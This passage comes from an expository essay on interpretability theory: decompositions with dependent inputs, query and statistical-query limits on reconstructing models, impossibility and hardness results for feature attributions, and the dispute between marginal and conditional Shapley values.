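Under this condition, called hierarchical orthogonality, an interaction must be uncorrelated with the effects of its own features, but the main effects of different features may still be correlated with each other. For AND with 90 percent agreement, the main effects return to −0.25 and +0.25, and the interaction is +0.05 when the bits agree and −0.45 when they disagree.

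Part of the variance now belongs to no single term, because the two main effects are positively correlated. Bastian and Rabitz divide each feature's contribution into a structural part (the variance of its own term) and a correlative part (the covariance of that term with the others).

| Two bits, AND | x₁ | x₂ | Interaction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
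| 90% agreement, Hoeffding's recipe | 81.8% | 81.8% | 67.3% | 231% |
| 90% agreement, hierarchical orthogonality | 25.3% + 20.2% | 25.3% + 20.2% | 9.1% | 100% |

In the last row, the first figure for each bit is the structural part and the second the correlative part.

Such a decomposition exists and is unique only if the features are not too strongly dependent. *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) requires that, for every way of dividing the features into two groups, the joint probability of any combination be at least some fixed positive multiple of what it would be if the groups were independent. The two bits meet this condition, because each way of disagreeing has a probability of 0.05, a fifth of the 0.25 it would have if the bits were independent. The bank's past applicants do not meet it, because none of them combined a home, a missed payment and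 no steady income, although some would be expected to if these features were independent.

Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, prove existence and uniqueness under two different assumptions:

- Two groups of features may share no information beyond what is in the features they have in common. In particular, no group may determine a feature outside it.
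- The remaining dependence must not be too strong. They put the strongest partial correlations between all groups of features into a matrix and require this matrix to be positive definite, which among other things keeps each correlation below 1.

They also prove that, under these assumptions, Hoeffding's method of conditional averages gives the right terms only if the features are independent. For two bits, they give exactly solvable equations, which produce the figures in the last row of the table.

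The bank's past applicants satisfy both assumptions. Only seven of the eight rows occur among them, so the output in the remaining row can be set to any value, and some value always makes the three-way term vanish. For rule A, with repayment as 1 and default as 0, that value is 2. Rule A therefore has no three-way interaction among these applicants, whereas a three-way interaction accounted for a quarter of its variance when the facts were independent and fair.

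Il Idrissi and colleagues suggest a second analysis that separates the effects of interaction from those of dependence by measuring interaction as if the features were independent. Measured this way, interaction again accounts for a third of the variation in AND, compared with 9 percent over the inputs that occur. Both figures are correct, and which one matters depends on whether the model will receive inputs where the dependence between the two bits no longer holds.

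Computing these decompositions for a large model is hard. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) calls it an open problem because no closed formulas exist for dependent features, though a recent algorithm estimates the terms using decision trees. Schmid and colleagues use a weaker condition, stacked orthogonality, which requires only that the sum of all terms of one order be uncorrelated with the sum of all lower-order terms. They fit a set of small neural networks, one for each term, to the model's outputs, and then move whatever lower-order terms can explain out of the higher-order ones. This gives each order a share without dividing it among features. For the correlated AND, order 1 gets 90.9 percent and order 2 gets 9.1 percent. With many features, they still have to combine all the terms they are not interested in into one remainder.

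### Splitting a function and factoring a distribution

The decompositions so far split a function into a sum. A probability distribution can also be split into simpler parts, but as a product. A function can be simple when its input distribution is complicated, and complicated when its input distribution is simple. XOR on independent bits has the simplest possible input distribution, but the function consists entirely of interaction. A linear model has no interactions, even if its inputs depend on one another in unknown ways.

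If all features are independent, their joint distribution is the product of their separate distributions. A weaker and more common kind of simplicity is conditional independence. Two features are conditionally independent given a third quantity z if

P(x₁, x₂ | z) = P(x₁ | z) · P(x₂ | z).

The two bits that agree 90 percent of the time could be copies of a hidden fair bit z, each correct about 94.7 percent of the time, with independent errors. The copies are strongly correlated, but once z is known, learning one gives no further information about the other.

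Conditional independence can make a distribution much easier to know. The joint distribution of 30 yes/no features generally takes 1,073,741,823 separate probabilities to specify. If the features are conditionally independent given one hidden bit, 61 are enough, one for the hidden bit and two for each feature.

Checking features in pairs cannot show that a distribution is simple. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent fair bits, and let x₃ be x₁ XOR x₂. The combinations 000, 011, 101 and 110 of (x₁, x₂, x₃) are then equally likely, and the other four never occur. Every pair of features is independent, because all four pairs of values appear equally often in any two positions, yet any two features determine the third. An analyst who checked only pairwise correlations would find none and could wrongly conclude that all eight combinations occur.

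Conditioning can also create dependence. Here, x₁ and x₂ are independent, but given x₃, each determines the other.

The triple also breaks the first assumption of Il Idrissi and colleagues, because two of its features determine the third. No unique decomposition exists in this case because a model that outputs x₃ and a model that computes x₁ XOR x₂ give the same answer on every input that occurs. The output is a pure main effect under the first description and a pure interaction under the second, and, as with rules A and B, the data give no basis for choosing between them.

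### The chain rule

Language models compute the probability of a text token by token, using the chain rule of probability. The chain rule is an identity that holds for every joint distribution, with the variables in any order. It assumes nothing about which variables depend on which, so applying it does not by itself break a huge distribution into manageable pieces.

For 30 yes/no features, the first factor takes one probability to specify. The second takes two because it depends on the first feature. The third takes four, and the thirtieth takes 536,870,912. The total is 1,073,741,823, the same number the joint distribution needs. In the XOR triple, the first two factors are always one half, and the third is 0 or 1, depending on the XOR of the first two bits. Changing the order of the bits doesn't help, since whichever comes last is the XOR of the other two.

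Factoring simplifies a distribution only if some factors depend on only part of what came before. Older language models treated each word as depending only on the last few, which is a conditional independence assumption. Current models condition on everything in their context window, the text they can process at once. With a vocabulary of 10⁴ tokens, the factor for the hundredth token must give probabilities for that token after each of 10³⁹⁶ possible beginnings. A model can store this only because a single network computes all the factors with the same weights. The chain rule doesn't show which earlier tokens matter jointly.

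Taking the logarithm of a probability turns the product into a sum, so one can also decompose the log-probability into main effects and interactions. In a softened version of the triple, x₃ equals x₁ XOR x₂ in 99 percent of cases. The joint log-probability is then a constant plus a single three-way interaction, with no main effects or pairwise interactions.

### Dependence on the encoding

The order of an interaction depends on how the inputs are encoded as well as on what the function does. In the XOR example, we can replace the features x₁ and x₂ with x₁ and y, where y is 1 if the two original bits differ and 0 otherwise. This loses no information, and the new features are still independent and fair. In this encoding, XOR is y, a main effect. But the new encoding complicates the function that outputs x₂, which was a main effect and is now x₁ XOR y, a pure interaction.

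Whether inputs interact also depends on the scale of the output. The area of a rectangle is its length times its width, so the two inputs interact, but the logarithm of the area is the sum of the logarithms of the length and width. Similarly, logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes/no outcomes, is additive in the log-odds of the outcome but not in its probability.

Caflisch and colleagues used this freedom to change how they generated a random path of interest rates. Such a path is normally generated month by month, but they generated the end point first, then the midpoint, then the quarter points, and so on. Owen explains that the average, the variance and the number of inputs stayed the same, but the first few inputs now accounted for more of the variation, which lowered the effective dimension.

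Bastian and Rabitz cite a theorem by Kolmogorov that any continuous function of many variables on a bounded cube can be built from addition and continuous functions of one variable. For d variables, it takes 2d + 1 sums. Each sum applies a one-variable function to every variable and adds the results, and its total then goes through one more such function. But these functions are highly irregular, so seeing them wouldn't help a person understand the original function.

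An encoding therefore helps a person only if its features also mean something to that person. Bastian and Rabitz expect low-order terms to suffice when the inputs are meaningfully defined in relation to the output, as they typically are in physical systems, where both are observable quantities. Pixels are not chosen this way, so a function that recognises cats from pixels might need interactions among hundreds of them, whereas it might need only a few low-order terms if its features were ears and whiskers.

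## Theorems on reconstructing a function from queries

The order of a function's interactions also determines how much work it takes to reconstruct the function from outside. Suppose a regulator can query a bank's model as often as she likes but cannot see its weights. If the model has 60 yes/no features and could compute any function of them, she would have to query all of the roughly 1.15 × 10¹⁸ possible inputs. At a million queries a second, that would take about 36,500 years.

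If she knows that the function has no interactions above order two, she needs only 1,831 queries. She queries the input with every feature at 0, then the 60 inputs with one feature at 1 and the 1,770 inputs with two features at 1. This gives her the anchored decomposition, with the all-zero input as its reference. A feature's main effect is the change in output from switching on that feature alone. The interaction between two features is the change from switching on both, minus their main effects. She can calculate the output for every row from the reference output, the main effects and the interactions.

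| Highest order of interaction | Coefficients to find | Time at a million queries per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | under a millisecond |
| 2 | 1,831 | 2 milliseconds |
| 3 | 36,051 | 36 milliseconds |
| 5 | 5,985,198 | 6 seconds |
| 10 | about 9.3 × 10¹⁰ | 26 hours |
| 20 | about 7.8 × 10¹⁵ | 246 years |
| 60 | about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ | 36,500 years |

Continuous features have infinitely many values, so no number of queries is enough without some limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose every feature runs from 0 to 1, and the output never changes by more than the largest change in any single feature (a Lipschitz condition). To know the output everywhere to within 0.05, the regulator needs a query within 0.05 of every input. Ten evenly spaced values per feature achieve this, so one feature takes 10 queries, three take 1,000 and sixty take 10⁶⁰. With fewer queries, some input would be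 more than 0.05 from all of them, and she could miss a bump in the function there. If the function is additive, she can try ten values of each feature separately, so sixty features take at most 600 queries.

All these reductions in the number of queries depend on knowing beforehand that the function is simple. If the bank's model is additive except that it approves everyone with one particular combination of the 60 facts, her 1,831 queries will almost certainly miss the exception.

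### What averages reveal

Many people have only records of a model's inputs and outputs, and many methods use such records only through averages. Methods for estimating main effects or correlations do this, and so does gradient descent, which updates the weights in a direction computed by averaging over examples.

Reyzin (2020), in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, surveys a model of such methods that Kearns introduced in 1993. The learner never sees an individual record. Instead she submits a statistical query, which asks for an average and so differs from a query in the ordinary sense. It consists of a function q of an input and its output, and a tolerance τ. She gets back some number within τ of

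E[q(X, f(X))].

Any number in that range is allowed, including the least helpful one. A smaller tolerance corresponds to more data. *A General Characterization of the Statistical Query Complexity* (2016) equates a tolerance of τ with 1/τ² records, so a tolerance of 0.001 corresponds to a million records.

Parity functions are very hard to learn from averages. Suppose f is the parity of an unknown subset of 60 features, each an independent fair bit, so that there are 2⁶⁰ possible subsets. If a learner guesses every feature in the subset but one, the parity of her guess is still uncorrelated with the output, because the missing feature flips the output half the time. She therefore can't tell from the averages that she is close.

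The general result, from 1994, uses the statistical query dimension. This is the largest number d for which a class contains d functions whose pairwise correlations are all at most 1/d in size. Any learner needs at least

(dτ² − 1)/2

statistical queries. For parities of 60 bits, d is 2⁶⁰, so with a tolerance of 0.001 she needs about 576 billion.

Reyzin gives a short proof by Szörényi, which is simpler still for parities. Write all outputs as +1 or −1, and let χ_S be the parity of the set S. Different parities are uncorrelated, so for any guess h,

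Σ E[h(X) · χ_S(X)]² ≤ 1, summing over all sets S.

At most 1/τ² parities, here a million, can then have a correlation of 0.001 or more with h. If the learner asks for the correlation between h and f and the answer is 0, she can rule out only those parities. Every other statistical query reduces to two such correlations, so it rules out at most two million of the 10¹⁸ candidates.

The difficulty extends to functions that are easy to read once someone has them. A decision tree with seven internal nodes can compute the parity of three features, and a tree with n nodes can compute the parity of about log n features. Trees with n nodes therefore include so many uncorrelated functions that no efficient method based on statistical queries can learn them all.

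Whether simple averages can detect the features in a parity also depends on the input distribution. If each feature is independently 1 only one time in a hundred, then in 98 percent of cases at most one of any twenty features is 1. The parity of those twenty then almost always equals their sum, which is additive, so each of them can be detected from simple averages.

The regulator can learn the parity of fair bits with 60 direct queries, one for each feature. In each query she sets one feature to 1 and the rest to 0, and the output is 1 exactly when that feature belongs to the set. Randomly chosen records also work, provided that she sees them individually and they contain no errors. Each record then gives a linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and slightly more than 60 records are usually enough to solve for the set by Gaussian elimination.

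Errors in the records make this much harder. If a fixed share of the outputs is wrong at random, the running time of the best general method Reyzin describes is 2 to a power proportional to n/log n. Researchers widely believe that no efficient method exists, and cryptographers have proposed encryption schemes based on variants of the problem. The problem is much easier for someone who can query the model. If the model computes the parity correctly on 90 percent of inputs, they can take a random input, flip one feature and see whether the output changes. At most 20 percent of such comparisons give the wrong result, so a majority vote over a few dozen is enough to tell whether the feature is in the set.

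So an outsider with millions of slightly unreliable records may be unable to find a function that a regulator with query access finds in minutes, although the regulator still has to know that the function is a parity. The theorem also does not establish how often gradient descent has trouble with parities in practice. Finding that out requires training experiments.

### What feature attributions leave open

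People often use a feature attribution instead of reconstructing the whole function. One popular method, SHAP, is based on Shapley values from game theory. For a model with n features, it gives feature i the score

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

summing over all sets S of other features. Here v(S) is the average output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others vary. The score is the average change from fixing feature i, over all orders in which one could fix the features.

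Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit on every method with two properties that SHAP shares with another popular method, Integrated Gradients:

- A complete method gives scores that add up to the model's output for the input in question minus its average output over a baseline distribution, such as the training data.
- A linear method, when applied to an additive function, gives each feature the score it would get if its own part of the function were the whole model.

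Completeness can cause trouble even with a single feature. Suppose a bank's score depends only on loan size, scaled from 0 to 1, and all sizes are equally common. Functions C and D are linear between the points in this table.

| Loan size | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Function D | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

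An applicant who has asked for a loan of size 0.5 wants to know whether to ask for slightly more or slightly less. She should ask for more under C and less under D. But both functions give her 0.6 and have an average of 0.4, so every complete method gives loan size a score of +0.2 for both, and she can't use the score to decide.

The theorem generalises this example under two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and the baseline includes some values outside the range she asks about. Second, the class of possible models can combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it, as neural networks of moderate size can.

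The proof starts with any two behaviours she wants to tell apart, such as rising and falling. Outside her range, one can tilt a straight piece of each function until its average reaches any desired value. Completeness then forces the two attributions to be equal. With many features, one adds up functions of single features, and linearity ensures that the others don't affect the result. Any test that relies only on the attribution must therefore satisfy

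specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Sensitivity is the test's guaranteed chance of reporting a fall when the function falls, and specificity is its guaranteed chance of not reporting a fall when the function rises. A coin flip gives 50 percent for both, so no test based on such an attribution can guarantee better results than guessing.

The failure comes from compressing a whole curve into one number that also depends on inputs far from the applicant's. Interactions aren't the cause, because the functions in this proof are additive. An attribution of zero is no safer to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' relative risk of death, a conclusion that the theorem shows doesn't follow.

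Because a guarantee over all models is demanding, the paper also considers averages. For functions of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution and suitable baselines, the sign of the attribution at x = 1 differs from the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. The experiments used ten networks trained on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images, and compared the attributions with how the networks' outputs changed when a feature moved by up to 10 percent of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Simple local methods, such as taking the gradient at the input, did much better on some of the tabular datasets but no better than guessing on images.

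The proposed remedy is to ask a precise question and answer it by querying the model. For example, does a 5 percent change in a feature ever move the output by more than 1 percent? If the output changes no faster than the feature, each random query within the 5 percent range has at least a 40 percent chance of exposing such an effect. Five queries then catch it more than 90 percent of the time, without false alarms. Ten features changing together, such as the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, would take an estimated 20,000 queries. By the same calculation, sixty pixels would take about 10²⁴. Direct evaluation therefore works well for questions about a few features, but the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, as it does for the full table.

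*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit. When features are strongly correlated, equally accurate models can rely on different ones. A ranking of features by importance then can't at once be faithful to each model, stay the same across these models, and order every pair of features.

### Questions that stay hard with the weights in hand

A developer who has the weights could in principle work out any fact about the function from them, so she doesn't need queries. Complexity theory studies how long such work takes. For an NP-complete problem, a proposed solution is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. A #P-complete problem asks for the number of solutions and is thought to be harder still.

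*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) classifies four questions about models with yes/no features by whether they can be answered in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the model.

| Question | Decision trees | Linear score with a cut-off | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of features to change to reverse this decision? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
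| What is the smallest set of features that settles this decision? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete (believed harder than NP) |
| Does this given set of features settle the decision? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| How many inputs with these feature values does the model accept? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Neural networks are hard in every row because they can compute any logical formula. With yes/no inputs, a unit that outputs max(0, 1 − x) computes NOT, and a unit that outputs max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes AND. Deciding whether such a network ever outputs 1 is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether a logical formula has a solution, which is the standard NP-complete problem. The same applies to checking properties, such as whether a missed payment leads to rejection regardless of the other facts.

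Neither trees nor linear scores are better overall. Counting is hard for linear scores only when the weights are elaborate, and it is fast when they are small whole numbers. For example, the score that approves anyone with at least 16 of 30 favourable signs accepts exactly 459,312,152 of the 1,073,741,824 possible applicants.

For linear scores, one can also quickly approximate the count to within any chosen percentage of its true value. Barceló and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no fast method can do this for neural networks in general. Random sampling doesn't solve the problem. With 10,000 random inputs, a developer can estimate the accepted share to within about one percentage point, but she can't tell a share of one in a trillion from zero.

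Attributions can be hard to compute as well. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for independent features, computing SHAP scores is exactly as hard as computing the model's average output. The scores give the average because they add up to the output minus the average, a property called completeness. Conversely, the scores can be found by computing the average under several altered input distributions and solving a system of linear equations. The scores are therefore fast to compute for linear regression and decision trees, but #P-hard for logistic regression, even though that model has no interactions in the log-odds.

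Dependence between features makes this worse. In one example, the model outputs one of its features, and the other features are conditionally independent given that one. A few dozen numbers can describe such a distribution for 30 features, yet even deciding whether a SHAP score exceeds a threshold is NP-hard in general.

These results on dependence concern the version of SHAP that respects the correlations in the data. Another version, interventional SHAP, replaces the missing features with values drawn independently of the known ones. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* that this version can be computed quickly for linear regression, decision trees and ensembles that add up the outputs of many trees, even with many kinds of dependent inputs. But Hooker's objection to relying on combinations that rarely occur applies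 to interventional SHAP too. For neural networks, even the simplest version of SHAP, which compares the input with a single reference input, is hard to compute.

### From the next token to the whole answer

A language model outputs the exact probability of each next token, but it doesn't directly output the probability that an answer contains, say, a dangerous instruction. That probability is a sum over every answer that contains one, and there are up to 10⁴⁰⁰ sequences of 100 tokens.

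A sum with that many terms isn't always hard to compute. If each token depended only on the one before, all beginnings ending in the same token would have the same probabilities for what follows. A program could therefore go through the answer position by position, keeping one running total for each possible current token. To find the probability that a given word occurs, it would keep two totals per token, one for beginnings that already contain the word and one for those that don't. With 10⁴ tokens and 100 positions, this takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do.

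Current language models condition on the whole text, so two different beginnings may never become interchangeable for predicting what follows. For example, a model could write 60 random bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and then a final token that is 1 if the bits satisfy some logical formula and 0 if they don't. Each token's probability given the preceding text is easy to compute. But the overall probability that the final token is 1 is the number of solutions to the formula divided by 2⁶⁰, so computing it is as hard as counting the solutions, a #P-complete problem. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues prove a related result for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and keep a running summary. Deciding whether such a network accepts at least one sequence of a given length is NP-hard.

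In practice, developers sample answers and count those that contain dangerous instructions. If they find none in 10,000 answers, they can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a service that gives a billion answers a day could still give 300,000 dangerous ones, so some researchers try to estimate the probability of rare outputs without waiting for them to appear.

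### Worst cases and trained models

The hardness results show that no known method is quick for every network in a class, but they don't show that any particular trained network is difficult to interpret. The networks in the proofs encode formulas chosen for the purpose, and all four of Barceló and colleagues' questions may be easy to answer for a large network that computes rule A. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest looking for the characteristics that make a model hard to interpret in practice.

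In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) study networks whose weights and internal signals can only be +1 or −1. SHAP scores for these networks can be computed in polynomial time if the width (the number of units in a layer) stays below a fixed limit, however many layers there are. If the number of layers is fixed but the width is unlimited, the problem remains hard. These results can guide the design of new models, but they help little with existing networks that are wide and have ordinary weights.

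Changing the question can also make a problem easier. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) look for a set of features that determines a model's output with a chosen probability, averaged over a fixed dataset. Adding a feature never lowers this average, so one can start with all the features and drop them one at a time, keeping only those whose removal would push the average below the target. This takes polynomial time for any model, including a black box. No feature can be removed from the resulting set without missing the target, though a smaller set may exist. For a single prediction, adding a feature can lower the probability, and the corresponding problem is NP-hard.

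Because the method considers only a fixed dataset, it can report features as sufficient even if the output depends entirely on other features. Two dozen independent fair features almost always distinguish 1,000 records from one another. When they do, they determine the output for every record, whatever function the model computes. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) covers explanations of what would have to change to reverse a decision. It reports that the complexity of computing them varies greatly with the type of model and is in many cases unknown.

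The attribution theorem is easier to apply to real models, because ordinary trained networks in the experiments failed in the way it predicts. However, gradients did better on tabular data, which leads Bilodeau and colleagues to conjecture that some trained functions are simpler than the theorem allows for.

The regulator also needs fewer queries if she accepts a small error rate. She can fit a formula with 1,831 coefficients to the bank's model without knowing whether higher-order interactions exist, and compare the two on 3,000 fresh applicants drawn at random. If they agree every time, she can be 95 percent confident that they disagree on fewer than about one applicant in a thousand. Unlike the full table, this test doesn't require more queries as features are added. But its guarantee covers only the population she sampled from. If next year's applicants are different, the formula may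 fail on combinations of features that used to be rare.

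## Tests of explanation methods when inputs are correlated

Many standard methods for explaining a model query it on combinations of feature values that are rare or never occur. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model whose features include sex and pregnancy. A method that shuffles the pregnancy column among the records queries the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. Someone who doesn't know the input distribution can't tell how much of an explanation comes from such queries.

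Suppose a bank's score is an applicant's income, f = x₁, and the bank also records savings, x₂. Both features have a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1), and their correlation is 0.8. A second score, g, equals f except that it is 10 whenever income and savings differ by more than 2. The 10 stands for whatever a trained model outputs where it had almost no data. Only 0.16 percent of applicants have a gap that large, so f and g give almost everyone the same score. But if an analyst pairs incomes and savings at random, 16 percent of the pairs differ by more than 2.

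### Partial dependence, permutation importance and Shapley values

A partial dependence plot shows how the average output changes with one feature. To plot it for savings, the analyst sets every applicant's savings to the same value x, leaves their incomes alone, and averages the outputs:

PD(x) = (1/N) Σ f(record i with savings set to x).

She then repeats this for other values of x. The curve for f is flat because f ignores savings. The curve for g rises from 0.5 at x = 0 to 5.4 at x = 2, because setting everyone's savings to 2 gives every applicant with a below-average income a score of 10.

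Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature. The analyst computes the average loss on her records, shuffles the feature's column at random, and computes the loss again. The increase is the feature's importance. If the target is income itself and the loss is squared error, savings have an importance of 0 in f and about 16 in g. Income, the only feature that f uses, has an importance of 2 in f.

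Shapley values average the effect of fixing a feature over all possible orders, and they come in two versions. In the marginal version (also called interventional or off-manifold), the analyst draws the features not yet fixed from their overall distribution, whatever the fixed values are. In the conditional version (also called observational or on-manifold), she draws them only from people who share the fixed values. For an applicant with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the averages of f are as follows.

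| Features fixed | Marginal average | Conditional average |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| income | 1 | 1 |
| savings | 0 | 0.8 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The marginal and conditional versions differ only in the third row, because people with savings of 1 have an average income of 0.8. If the analyst fixes income first, income adds 1 and savings add nothing in both versions. If she fixes savings first, income still adds 1 and savings add nothing in the marginal version, but in the conditional version savings add 0.8 and income adds 0.2. Averaged over both orders, the marginal values are 1 for income and 0 for savings, and the conditional values are 0.6 for income and 0.4 for savings.

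If the correlation is ρ, this applicant's conditional values are 1 − ρ/2 for income and ρ/2 for savings. With the same function, savings can therefore get anything from no credit, if the features are uncorrelated, to half the credit, if savings always match income. Someone who knows the formula for f but not the correlation can't compute these values.

### Accumulated local effects

In principle, the analyst could avoid impossible combinations by averaging the outputs only over applicants who actually have savings of x. For f, however, this gives a line with a slope of 0.8, although f ignores savings. The line shows the effect of income, which rises along with savings. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects to avoid both this error and the extrapolation in partial dependence plots. *BRP-GABLE*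 (2026) describes the steps for a model of patients' survival:

1. Divide the observed range of the feature into intervals, here 20 of them set by quantiles, so that each holds about the same number of records.
2. For each record in an interval, find how much the output changes when the feature moves from the lower to the upper end of that interval and all other features keep their observed values.
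3. Average these changes within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the current one, and shift the whole curve so that it is centred on zero.

Each applicant's savings change only slightly, so most queries stay close to real applicants. Taking differences also removes the effect of income, which doesn't change within a record. The following table compares the methods on the two scores. The accumulated effects use narrow intervals, and the Shapley values are for the applicant with x₁ = x₂ = 1.

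| | Score f | Score g |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence, rise as savings go from 0 to 2 | 0 | 4.9 |
| Accumulated local effects, rise over the same range | 0 | 0.17 |
| Permutation importance of savings | 0 | 16 |
| Marginal Shapley values of income and savings | 1 and 0 | 0.79 and 0.19 |
| Conditional Shapley values of income and savings | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.59 and 0.39 |

Accumulated local effects still need enough records in each interval. Narrow intervals leave few records to average, but widening them brings back some extrapolation. The curve for a single feature also hides interactions, as does any average over the other features.

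### Extrapolation in trained models

Score g misbehaves by design, so it doesn't show that ordinary trained models do the same. Hooker and Mentch tested whether they do, using data from a known linear function of ten features. Features x₁ to x₅ had a coefficient of 1, x₆ had no effect, and the other four had coefficients of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Each feature was uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and only x₁ and x₂ were correlated. In each of 50 simulations, they drew 2,000 records and trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees), a small neural network and a linear model.

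Without correlation, permutation importance ranked the features correctly for all three models. With a correlation of 0.9, for both the forests and the networks, it ranked x₁ and x₂ above the three other features with the same coefficient, and often above the feature with a coefficient of 1.2. The ranking stayed correct for the linear models, so permuting correlated features did not distort it when the model extrapolated correctly.

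In a second set of simulations, x₁ and x₂ had coefficients of 0.8, so their average rank should have been 4, counting from the least important. Larger samples removed the error when the correlation was weak, but when it was strong, the average rank stayed at 5 or higher even with 5,000 records.

Hooker and Mentch showed why with a simpler simulation. They trained random forests on 200 records in which the outcome was x₁ plus a little noise, and x₂ was irrelevant but had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. Among real records, the forests' output depended almost only on x₁. There were no records with high x₁ and low x₂, so for those inputs each tree averaged the outcomes of distant records. Some trees used records with a similar x₁ and others used records with a similar x₂, so the forests' output there depended on both. Shuffling x₂ creates many inputs in such empty regions, so x₂ appears to matter.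 Neural networks trained on different samples instead gave widely different outputs where there were no data.

The paper recommends alternatives that stay within the data, such as drawing new values of a feature from its distribution given the other features, or removing the feature and retraining the model. In simulations with 200 records, four measures of this kind ranked the features in the same order. They also gave less importance to x₁ and x₂ when these were correlated, since each can partly replace the other. In the income example, redrawing income given savings reduces its importance in f from 2 to 0.72. If the analyst instead retrains without income, the new model can estimate income from savings, and its squared error is only 0.36.

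Retraining shows how well the outcome can be predicted without a feature, but a regulator may want to know whether the model in use relies on that feature. Researchers have not settled on one replacement. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, propose two importance measures that account for dependence between features, along with restricted designs for accumulated local effects plots. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) notes that importance measures based on marginal and conditional distributions often differ drastically when features are highly correlated, and that both have serious shortcomings.

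### True to the model or true to the data

This disagreement is sharpest over Shapley values, where each side regards the other's result as a mistake. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the marginal version. They treat a model as a device whose inputs cause its output, and distinguish an applicant's real savings from the number typed into the savings field. To find out what the savings field contributes, one changes that number and leaves the income field alone. They argue that the correlation between real incomes and real savings exists outside the model, so it shouldn't affect the answer. On this view, giving savings 0.4 is wrong because f never uses them.

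They also compared the two versions on linear functions, where they took the correct value for a feature to be its weight times its distance from the average. The marginal values came closer to this product on simulated data with three and ten features and on motion data from smartphones. But for linear functions the marginal Shapley value is exactly this product, so the tests couldn't have favoured the conditional version.

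In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) defend conditional Shapley values. The data manifold is the region of feature combinations that actually occur. Frye and colleagues think that two models with the same outputs throughout this region should receive the same explanation. Conditional values guarantee this, whereas marginal values also depend on how the models behave outside it, where they had no training data.

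They show how this could hide discrimination. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The retrained model made the same predictions as the original for 98.5 percent of the data. Its marginal Shapley value for sex, averaged over people, was zero, but the conditional values were similar for both models. A company could use such a model to pass an audit while treating men and women much as before.

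Frye and colleagues also tested both versions on artificial data with a known explanation. Each of 10,000 records had 20 features, which were noisy copies of one hidden bit. In the outliers, which made up 1 percent of the records, the first five features copied the opposite bit instead. A model learned to detect the outliers with perfect accuracy. An explanation counted as correct if it gave those five features the five largest values. The marginal version failed for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional version failed far less often, but Frye and colleagues computed its values from the true distribution, which an analyst wouldn't normally have.

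Conditional values have a weakness too. They are almost the same for f and g, so they don't show that g would give a score of 10 to an applicant with a high income and no savings. Partial dependence and permutation importance both show that something is odd about g. If the bank starts to attract such applicants, g's behaviour outside the old data will matter.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the application. Marginal values are true to the model, so they suit a loan applicant who wants to know why a particular bank refused her. A scientist who uses the model to learn about the world is better served by conditional values, which are true to the data.

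They tested the first case with a model trained on a large set of loans to predict default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. But this test changes one feature at a time while holding the others fixed, as the marginal version also assumes. A real applicant whose income rises will probably also save more. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) argues against ignoring such effects and uses knowledge of what causes what to separate a feature's direct effect on the output from its effect through other features.

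For the second case, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes in patients with a blood cancer and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of them plus noise. They then trained a linear model that tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values, because conditional values also gave credit to genes that the model had left out. A different linear model, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, did about as well with marginal values. That model took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

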